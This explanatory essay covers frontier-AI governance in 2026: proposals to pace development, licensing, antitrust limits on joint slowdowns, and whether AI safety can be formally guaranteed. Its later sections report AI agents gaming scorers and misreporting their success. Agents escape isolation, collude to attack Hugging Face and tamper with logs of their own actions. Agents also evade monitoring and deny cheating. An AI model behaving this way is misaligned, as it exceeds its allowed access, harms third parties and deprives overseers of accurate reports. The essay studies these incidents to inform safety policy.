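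In the November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In terms of the arithmetic, he is saying that developers can choose their own *p*. He thinks they can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

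Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for later ones. This disagreement matters more than the details, because if no known practice can reduce the risk from a superintelligence from 2% to 0.5%, persuading all five developers to adopt the known practices achieves nothing except perhaps delay.

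Other critics accept the direction but want to go much further. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports the requirements for risk assessment, testing and evaluators. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and so probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate.

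Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares developers to people driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 after seeing the waiting period Anthropic was trying out. Either way, he says, the driver has to stop. His comparison assumes that nobody can see the edge. A driver who can see 30 metres ahead is safe if the car can stop within that distance, so a slower pace could be enough if dangerous abilities give some warning and developers are ready to stop when they see it. Slowing down without agreeing on what should make them stop would be much harder to defend.

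### What "pacing" means

The main objection to this approach is that its supporters have not agreed on what it would require. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says of pacing that "no one knows what that means" or how to implement it. As a result, opponents attack proposals nobody has made, and supporters promise benefits their preferred rules might not bring.

Leicht separates pacing from safety legislation. A government could require strict safety tests without caring how fast AI improves, or it could slow progress while imposing no other safety duties, simply to give institutions and cyberdefenders time to adapt. Even people who want rapid progress might accept the second, he suggests, because it could spare the industry a much harsher crackdown. He then distinguishes three kinds of pacing:

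- Input limits reduce the resources, such as computing power, that go into developing AI.
- Safety gates require developers to meet a safety standard before they go further.
- Speed limits allow only so much progress in a given time.

A company that passes every safety test within a week of finishing each model may continue immediately under a safety gate, but a speed limit would make it wait however good its results are. If the company discovers a more efficient way to train its models, it could comply with an input limit and still improve them faster than before.

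People who support "pacing the frontier" already disagree along these lines. Amodei prefers a safety gate and a waiting period that acts as a speed limit. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, prefer an input limit, under which companies would move computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work, and auditors would check the figures. On the day of Amodei's November essay, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards proved effective. According to Parekh, they named no one to enforce the limits.

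Rivals cannot keep or break a promise whose content nobody has specified, although some vagueness is normal at the start of a negotiation, and they may find it easier to settle the details once they have accepted the principle. Leicht would combine all three kinds in sequence. He thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, although companies could probably game them. He also thinks time is short, because he expects the speed of progress to alarm politicians sooner or later. If nobody has worked out a good method by then, he expects them to use a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two or banning the deployment of new models.

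## The view that rival companies should not set the limits themselves

Some critics of an agreement among developers want limits on AI but expect companies to write limits that suit themselves, so they want public authorities to write them instead. Others think slowing down is a mistake, and suspect the leading companies of asking for it to hold everyone else back. Both kinds of critics worry about a cartel, a group of rivals that agree not to compete with one another. American courts have spent more than a century separating cartels from legitimate cooperation, so a reader can use their rulings to check which parts of a shared protocol would face legal problems.

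### Inspectors without the state behind them

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies political communication, agrees with Amodei's September essay that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He believes that Amodei is sincere and calls the essay's three steps "potentially good ideas", but he objects to who would be in charge. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public when the essay appeared, and Karpf expects the company to revise any commitment that gets in its way.

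Karpf concentrates on the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors inside banks. He replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and he thinks such monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf expects that an evaluator earning a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. He also cites the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

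The Enron case supports only part of this. American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor, but the company chose and paid the auditor. A law requiring developers to admit evaluators could repeat this mistake unless someone other than the developer chose and paid the evaluators. Government inspectors can also leave for better-paid jobs in industry, but a developer can't dismiss them for findings it dislikes.

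Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. In the September essay, Amodei called on governments to make other frontier companies admit evaluators, a step that a White House accord has since encouraged. Karpf is more persuasive on who shapes the rules. A company that asks the government to require tests it already runs is asking for a rule that places little new burden on it and more on its rivals.

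Some critics would start with existing law. Karpf points to Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who thinks the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. In November, four advocacy groups filed a complaint under California's law on unfair business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a state court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI agents acted outside human control. Such orders would bind each company without any agreement among the companies.

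But courts usually act after something has gone wrong. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, observes that if liability after the event were enough, it would be hard to explain why so many bodies set standards in advance for buildings, electrical goods and medical devices. Liability is even less adequate for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to sue.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". They want a structure for safety talks that can serve until Washington provides "real leadership". In their view, companies may talk about safety in the meantime, but without special protection and without taking over the government's job.

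### Licensing on the model of aviation

Some developers also want binding rules. In June 2026, three months before he proposed pacing, Amodei asked for a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if their makers are careless.

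Under his plan, every model above a set amount of training computation would have to undergo outside testing for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated research that could speed up the other three

If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. It could use this power only for the four listed dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The testers could work for a government agency, or for private organisations that the government had authorised and inspected. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

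Amodei had previously supported only transparency laws, which require companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the worst risks. He thought the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model showed that transparency laws were no longer enough. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in the same month. Khan (2026) examined it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. The two leading companies had therefore both proposed federal rules before they began discussing a common pace.

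Unlike an aircraft design, an AI can do damage before its developer releases it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped from inside OpenAI, so a government power to block releases would not have stopped them. Amodei's November principles address this by extending that power to training and internal use.

A second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that a licence is only as good as the test behind it, and a government agency would know no more than the companies about how to make a superintelligence friendly. Public law can change who decides and who has to obey, and it can give a regulator the power to refuse, but it can't supply the missing science. MIRI would say that the only honest licensing decision at present is to refuse, which would make licensing a halt in practice.

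Legislation is also slow. Amodei himself writes that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. Hovenkamp prefers private standards bodies, or a mixture of public and private ones, because he thinks lawmaking involves too many interest groups and can't keep up with rapid change. The political prospects were also poor at the end of 2026. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for the November proposals.

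### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks thinks licensing is the wrong goal. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he called Amodei's proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait for testing and approval while China accepted no such constraint. He also saw a dispute over access, and said Amodei believed frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute".

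This is a serious objection to an approval system, because AI models go out of date within months. Fortune replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That shows regulation need not ruin an industry, but it is little evidence that a slow queue suits this one. Still, a queue that every American developer has to join doesn't change their order relative to one another. The delay would put them at a disadvantage mainly against developers abroad, and people would have to wait longer to use the models.

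Sacks's second accusation is that the companies want rules for their own benefit. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. A month later, an opinion article, Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), said Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Rules that cost every developer the same do favor large companies. If testing and paperwork hypothetically cost each developer $50 million, a company with billions in revenue can easily afford it, while a new one may never start.

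Amodei answers that his proposals exempt small companies. In a post archived by The Code, a newsletter, he says that SB 53, the Californian transparency law that Anthropic supported, exempts every company below a $500 million threshold. He also wants stricter tests for frontier models than for others, and says that the pacing Anthropic envisages would slow the very best models without constraining those catching up. This answers the complaint about start-ups, but it is a weaker answer for a large challenger, which could catch up with the leaders but would then face the same limit and so might never overtake them.

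President Trump has attacked the proposals from nearly the opposite side, asking why the companies would want regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Rules might hurt the whole industry and still hurt challengers most, but it would be odd for companies seeking profit to lobby for rules that would ruin them. A rule can also both serve a company's interests and protect the public. Critics can judge whether a particular rule does so by examining its thresholds, exemptions and costs, without guessing at anyone's motives.

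In September, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. This is a poor test of their motives, since even a sincere company has reason not to slow down alone. A fairer test is whether a company makes smaller sacrifices that don't depend on its rivals. Altman passed a version of this test when, as Berkowitz reports, he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, although he was postponing a share sale rather than a model.

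A company can legally slow down on its own, but two rivals that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law.

### Why courts distinguish a slowdown from a standard

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal *per se*, which means the court won't consider justifications once a plaintiff proves the agreement existed. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that "output" includes developing products as well as selling them. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

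The law is this harsh because customers get better and cheaper products when each company fears that another will offer them first. An agreement to hold products back removes that fear, and the Supreme Court has found such agreements so likely to be harmful that examining each excuse isn't worth the trouble. AI companies would have a commercial reason to slow down together, since training new models is very expensive and an agreement would let them earn money from the old ones for longer. Hovenkamp warns that competitors who choose a common pace will choose the most profitable one, which will almost certainly be much slower than the best one for the public. Outsiders might therefore be unable to tell a cartel from a sincere safety pact.

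A safety standard is less restrictive because it specifies what a product must do to be safe but leaves every company free to meet the specification sooner or more cheaply than its rivals. Buyers also learn something about the product. About 600 private standards bodies operate in the United States, according to Hovenkamp, and courts have mostly tolerated them since a 1925 Supreme Court case about maple flooring. After a period of strong suspicion in the 1960s, courts now apply the rule of reason to genuine standard-setting. A challenger has to prove that the body has market power and that its standard actually limits competition on price or quality.

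In the leading case, *Eliason*, the National Sanitation Foundation had refused to approve a company's design for commercial refrigerators. The court upheld the refusal because the requirements were reasonable and manufacturers could consult them in advance. To win, the company would have had to show that the foundation discriminated against it or that the whole scheme was plainly unreasonable. Members of a standards body may even agree not to use a product that the body has found unsafe.

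This protection depends on honest procedures. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel electrical conduit organised votes inside a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its building code, regardless of the plastic conduit's merits. In *Hydrolevel*, competitors used false statements to get an engineering society to reject another company's product. The courts imposed liability in both cases. An AI standards body controlled by the leading developers would also risk liability if it failed a rival's model on weak evidence.

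Developers can't be sure that calling a slowdown a safety measure would protect it from an antitrust challenge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But a company lawyer has to consider that testing this in court could take years, and that a company that lost could have to pay three times the actual loss in damages.

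Felstead also identifies a conflict between competition law and AI safety. A pause is more likely to hold if the parties make firm commitments, notify one another of failed tests, check compliance and punish defection, but each of these features is also evidence of an agreement in restraint of trade. A vague declaration is safer in court but does less to reduce the risk from AI.

### The subscribers' lawsuit and the request for a waiver

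On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued in the federal court for the Northern District of California on behalf of all such subscribers in the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they accuse the companies of making an illegal deal to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. They argue that a slower pace makes a paid subscription worth less. They object to a private agreement, but not to the companies asking for regulation or even for an exemption. No ruling was publicly known by early December.

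The plaintiffs will probably struggle most to show that an agreement exists. Publicly praising the same idea is much weaker than committing to a particular pace. The case would look stronger if the companies later slowed by similar amounts or set terms in private meetings. The suit may affect behaviour whatever its outcome, because it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the specific promises that would make pacing work.

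Amodei had foreseen the problem. According to Huamani, he wrote that the government should mediate between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Both may be right, because they may have different activities in mind. OpenAI can admit evaluators without consulting a competition lawyer, but an agreement between companies to limit the growth of capabilities risks violating the Sherman Act. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, supports Altman's side and finds more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

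The request met resistance in Washington. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to put an exemption into defence legislation, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October the companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go considerably further than a waiver for conversations, which makes the suspicion easier to understand.

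Competition experts were also mostly against an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel whether a safety agreement to slow new capabilities should count as ordinary cooperation or needed special protection. The most common answer was that Congress should not create an exemption but guidance from the enforcement agencies would help. One expert warned of industries setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another, citing the engineers' case, did not want agencies to weigh safety against lost competition, because they have no expertise in it and advocates of many other social goals might then claim the same treatment. A third preferred direct regulation of AI to any arrangement among the companies. At least one was willing to consider an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel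 and published the answers without names, so they are better evidence of the main arguments than of how opinion divides among specialists.

Guidance would have a limited effect, because only a statute could remove the legal risk. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs like the subscribers, and Felstead points out that state attorneys general can sue even when federal enforcers don't. He suggests guidelines explaining when a pause would come under the rule of reason, and these might persuade a judge. In an earlier Lawfare article, he also proposed legal safe harbours modelled on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats.

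### Which terms of a protocol are risky

Felstead bases part of his analysis on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk varies with how the companies commit themselves. Putting his conclusions together with Hovenkamp's account of standards bodies suggests a rough ranking:

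| Term | Legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A developer pauses, or admits evaluators, by its own decision | Low | It has agreed nothing with a rival |
| Developers share safety findings or test models jointly | Low to moderate | The rule of reason should apply, unless they also exchange release dates or business plans |
| A standards body sets common safety tests | Low to moderate | Courts defer to fair procedures |
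| Members promise not to release models that fail those tests | Moderate | The promise limits output, but only of products found unsafe |
| Each developer signs with the same auditor, who can order pauses | Moderate to high | Rivals have no direct contract, but one developer's failure stops another's work |
| Rivals agree to pause together after a failed test | High | A court may treat it as a plain limit on output |
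| Rivals agree on a maximum pace, a computing budget or release dates | Very high | The limit applies even to models that pass every test |

In Leicht's terms, safety gates are much easier to defend than speed limits or input limits. Developers could probably agree on a good deal of testing and reporting now, so the law is a poor excuse for doing nothing. But Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of an investigation may deter even clearly beneficial work of this kind.

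A speed limit is most useful when the tests are unreliable, because it gives people time to notice dangers that the tests missed. If the sceptics about testing are right, developers can't agree among themselves on the safeguard they most need without legal risk. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. However, he considers it the least likely remedy in the near term.

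## Whether friendliness can be guaranteed

Every fallback rests on the premise that developers cannot guarantee a Friendly AI. The theorems that some computer scientists take as proof of this still leave a kind of guarantee possible, though engineers are a long way from achieving it.

### From the halting problem to the harming problem

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a second program that uses H to predict its own behavior and does the opposite, running forever if H predicts it will stop and stopping if H predicts it will run forever. H would be wrong about this second program, so H cannot exist.

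Henry Rice extended the result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No general method can decide, for instance, whether a program accepts exactly one password. The theorem does not apply to facts about a program's text, such as its length.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this reasoning to AI, and a journal published their paper in 2021. They asked whether anyone could write a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always correctly predicts whether running program *R* on input *D* will harm people. They proved in four steps that nobody can:

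1. Assume that Harm exists.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can hurt nobody. If *T* finishes, the new program carries out a harmful act.
3. The new program harms people if and only if *T* stops, so applying Harm to the new program reveals whether *T* stops.
4. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

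"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that a superintelligence could run any program that any computer can run. It defines containment as preventing the superintelligence from acting when it would cause harm and letting it act otherwise. This requires an algorithm that can always determine whether a program would cause harm. The paper argues that no such algorithm can exist and concludes that containment is impossible in principle.

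### What the theorems leave open

The proof is correct, but it concerns a procedure that has to be right about every possible program. Developers don't need one, because they could choose to build only a program that comes with a proof of safety. They could also use a checker that is allowed to answer "don't know", since Turing's argument excludes only a checker that always answers and is always right. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs, but it need never approve a dangerous one.

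Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size for a very simple theoretical computer. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. At the time, people believed that about 40 programs of the smallest unsolved size would run forever, but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains undecidable, but people solved this case by studying the particular programs.

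Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers already use formal verification, mathematical proof that software does what it should, for restricted kinds of program such as train scheduling. They think it cannot help with a superintelligence, because its programmers would use a general-purpose language and its input would be the state of the world. But seL4, the verified core of an operating system, is written in the general-purpose language C, and its proofs hold whatever other programs run on it. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. seL4 therefore shows that neither a general-purpose language nor unpredictable input makes proof impossible. It is no evidence that anyone can verify a superintelligence, which would be vastly more complex than an operating system's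 core.

The theorem also applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones anyway. They doubt that a superintelligence would also be safe in practice. This doubt is reasonable, but it comes from what a superintelligence might do, and computability theory adds little to it.

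Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more broadly that people will be unable to predict, understand, verify or control an AI smarter than themselves. He makes this case in a series of papers and a 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. He reasons that anyone who could foresee every decision of a superintelligence could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as intelligent. He argues that verification never ends, because whatever verifies an AI must itself be verified. He also argues that a perfectly obedient AI could not comply with an order to disobey.

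These are good arguments against perfect control, but a guarantee requires much less. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but a programmer can prove that it will never make an illegal one. The chain of verifiers can end with a program short enough for people to read. The order to disobey shows only that no system can follow contradictory instructions. Yampolskiy is right that some risk always remains, since hardware fails and people make wrong assumptions. That rules out certainty but not the near-certainty that proponents of Friendly AI wanted.

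### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe how a developer might obtain a guarantee for one particular system. The developer would need three things, each of which can be weak or strong:

| Part | Purpose | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts how the AI's outputs would affect the world | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
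| Safety specification | Defines mathematically which effects are acceptable | Plain-language rules that another AI interprets | Formal rules whose every part people have audited |
| Verifier | Establishes how well the AI meets the specification, according to the world model | A standard set of tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

For a self-driving car, the specification might be a set of rules for driving lawfully and avoiding collisions. The world model would describe the road, the weather and the behaviour of other drivers, and the verifier would calculate how often the car could break the rules. While the car drives, monitors would check that the model's assumptions still hold and hand control to a simpler backup system if they don't. Nobody would need to understand how the AI reaches its decisions, which matters because MIRI's case relies partly on the fact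 that nobody can read an AI's behaviour from its weights.

Dalrymple and colleagues do not think tests alone can provide such a guarantee. If a car has driven a million miles without a failure, standard statistics support 95% confidence only that it fails less than about three times per million miles, and only if future journeys resemble the tests. That assumption does not hold if an AI can recognise a test and behave well only then. They also note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day.

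A proof has a similar weakness, because it is only as reliable as the world model it uses. If the model has even a small chance of being wrong at each step, the guarantee is less likely to hold as the plan gets longer, just as Yudkowsky's self-modifying AI becomes less likely to keep its goals with each change to its code.

A guarantee would require an accurate enough model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such models are possible if an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity is possible, because the AI would need one itself. But the AI's model would only have to be good enough to find one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan that might do harm. The AI's model might also be too complicated for people to audit. They argue more convincingly that every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal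 model at least makes those assumptions visible.

People are especially hard to model. The suggested solution is to describe a set of things a person might do and prove that the AI is safe whichever of them happens. This avoids having to predict anyone's behaviour, but the guarantee doesn't cover sabotage if the set leaves out what a saboteur would do, and if the set includes everything a person could do, hardly any useful action can be proven safe, since someone could misuse almost anything.

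Writing the specification is harder still. A developer might require that a chatbot never give harmful advice, but whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and on countless facts about their circumstances. The developer could instead forbid only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but this would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until an AI starts trying to reduce complaints. Learning the specification from people's choices doesn't solve the problem either, because even unlimited data usually fit several different sets of preferences.

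A guarantee that an AI is safe would not guarantee that it is friendly, because a verifier might show that the AI will not cause certain listed harms without showing that its goals are good for humanity. Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications on a scale whose top level would cover everything people might want in every situation, and nobody has come close to writing such a specification.

### What researchers have built since

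The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, started the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

The programme has since become less ambitious about AI itself. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so there was much less reason to train specialised ones to write proofs. According to Ammann, who now directs the programme, ARIA moved the £18 million meant for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends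 in 2027, will concentrate first on cybersecurity, where verified software could withstand attacks by AI. This would help protect computers from AIs, but it wouldn't guarantee that the AIs are safe.

Work on verifying AI agents is at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still calls it a "vision" to have learned world models that people can formally analyse, although it cites methods that can measure some of a model's errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas and Nowroozi, 2026) reviewed research published since 2022 and found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for the plans agents make to complete whole tasks.

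Their review also describes a "verifier tax". In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a safeguard that checked each action separately blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. A company whose product worked so rarely would soon lose its customers to a less careful rival.

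### Why cheaper proofs are not enough

By late 2026, AI systems were settling long-open mathematical problems with proofs that a computer could check. Proving even simple properties of software used to take a great deal of expert labour, and AI removes much of that obstacle. People also don't have to trust the AI that found a proof because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check it. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple adds that an AI would find it much harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

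But a mathematical conjecture is already a precise statement when an AI begins work on it, and nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI not to harm humanity. If a developer demanded a proof that no action would kill anyone within a day, a plan to poison a city's water slowly could meet the requirement, and the proof checker would be correct to accept the proof. As proving becomes easier, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

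AI can also help with specifications, for instance by finding cases where two versions disagree, but it was not yet dependable at this in the research that Dantas and Nowroozi reviewed. On one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language. Newer models may do much better, but people would still have to judge whether the formal version captured what they wanted. They would also need to watch for a model that deliberately suggested a flawed specification.

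### What the Hugging Face agents did and why

Without proofs of friendliness, developers have to judge AIs by their behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face in unusual detail. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned.

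OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours beforehand took part.

Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks and wanted to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. At least 20% showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. When they gave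 a reason, it was to fool the scorer, not people.

OpenAI chose the dates for the investigation and agreed the questions in advance. There was so much material that the researchers had to rely heavily on AI agents to read it, and these were often unreliable. The researchers did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents being investigated would have done something worse in other circumstances. The evidence is strong that those agents knowingly broke rules and cooperated to do so, but it doesn't settle how dangerous their motives would be in a more capable system.

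The incident also shows how a safety proof can fail. If OpenAI had proved each agent safe on the assumption that the agents could not communicate, the guarantee would not have held, because they did communicate. Even specialists did not expect this. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators admits having thought that reports of agents "leaving notes" for one another might be garbled. OpenAI learned of the breach only a week afterwards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

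### How often agents cheat

Some newer models cheat much less. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. In one scenario described by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a file another team was using and didn't report it. The rates vary enormously:

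| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. This is encouraging because it suggests that making AI more capable doesn't inevitably lead to cheating, and that other developers could reduce it. But even a rate of 0.8% is far from a guarantee. If each task carried that risk independently, an agent would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

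Evidence from actual use is similar. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which agents wrote software for real users. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%.

Telling agents not to cheat helps, but not reliably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking tasks with increasingly strict instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the instructions. Asking them afterwards whether they cheated doesn't solve the problem either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the five models in a British government test would not admit it. Both studies date from July, before the models with the lowest cheating rates were released.

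An agent's behaviour when tested alone may also reveal little about how it behaves in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer that tested agents one at a time could record a very low rate of cheating and still be unprepared for another incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

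### Too late rather than impossible

Little evidence supports the claim that friendliness is impossible to guarantee in principle. No theorem rules out designing a particular AI together with a proof that it is safe. Friendliness in the full sense might still be impossible to guarantee if people can't write down what they want, but nobody has proved that they can't.

There is much better evidence that a guarantee will not arrive in time. Companies are already running agents that break rules in ways nobody predicted, and researchers can't yet verify an ordinary agent's plan for a whole task. MIRI concludes from this that development should stop, but the same evidence also supports moving more slowly, if someone uses the extra time to work on specifications and world models.

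Safeguards currently make agents much less useful, which is also an obstacle to guaranteeing friendliness. AI may reduce this obstacle by making proofs easier to produce. Developers have difficulty showing rivals that a system is friendly mostly because they lack proofs. A rival can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, although it would still need to confirm that the proof describes the system the developer is running.

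Narrower guarantees could come sooner. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips with a provably reliable remote off switch. Neither would make an AI friendly, but developers could start using them without first defining friendliness.

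## What a minimum protocol would contain and how much risk it would remove

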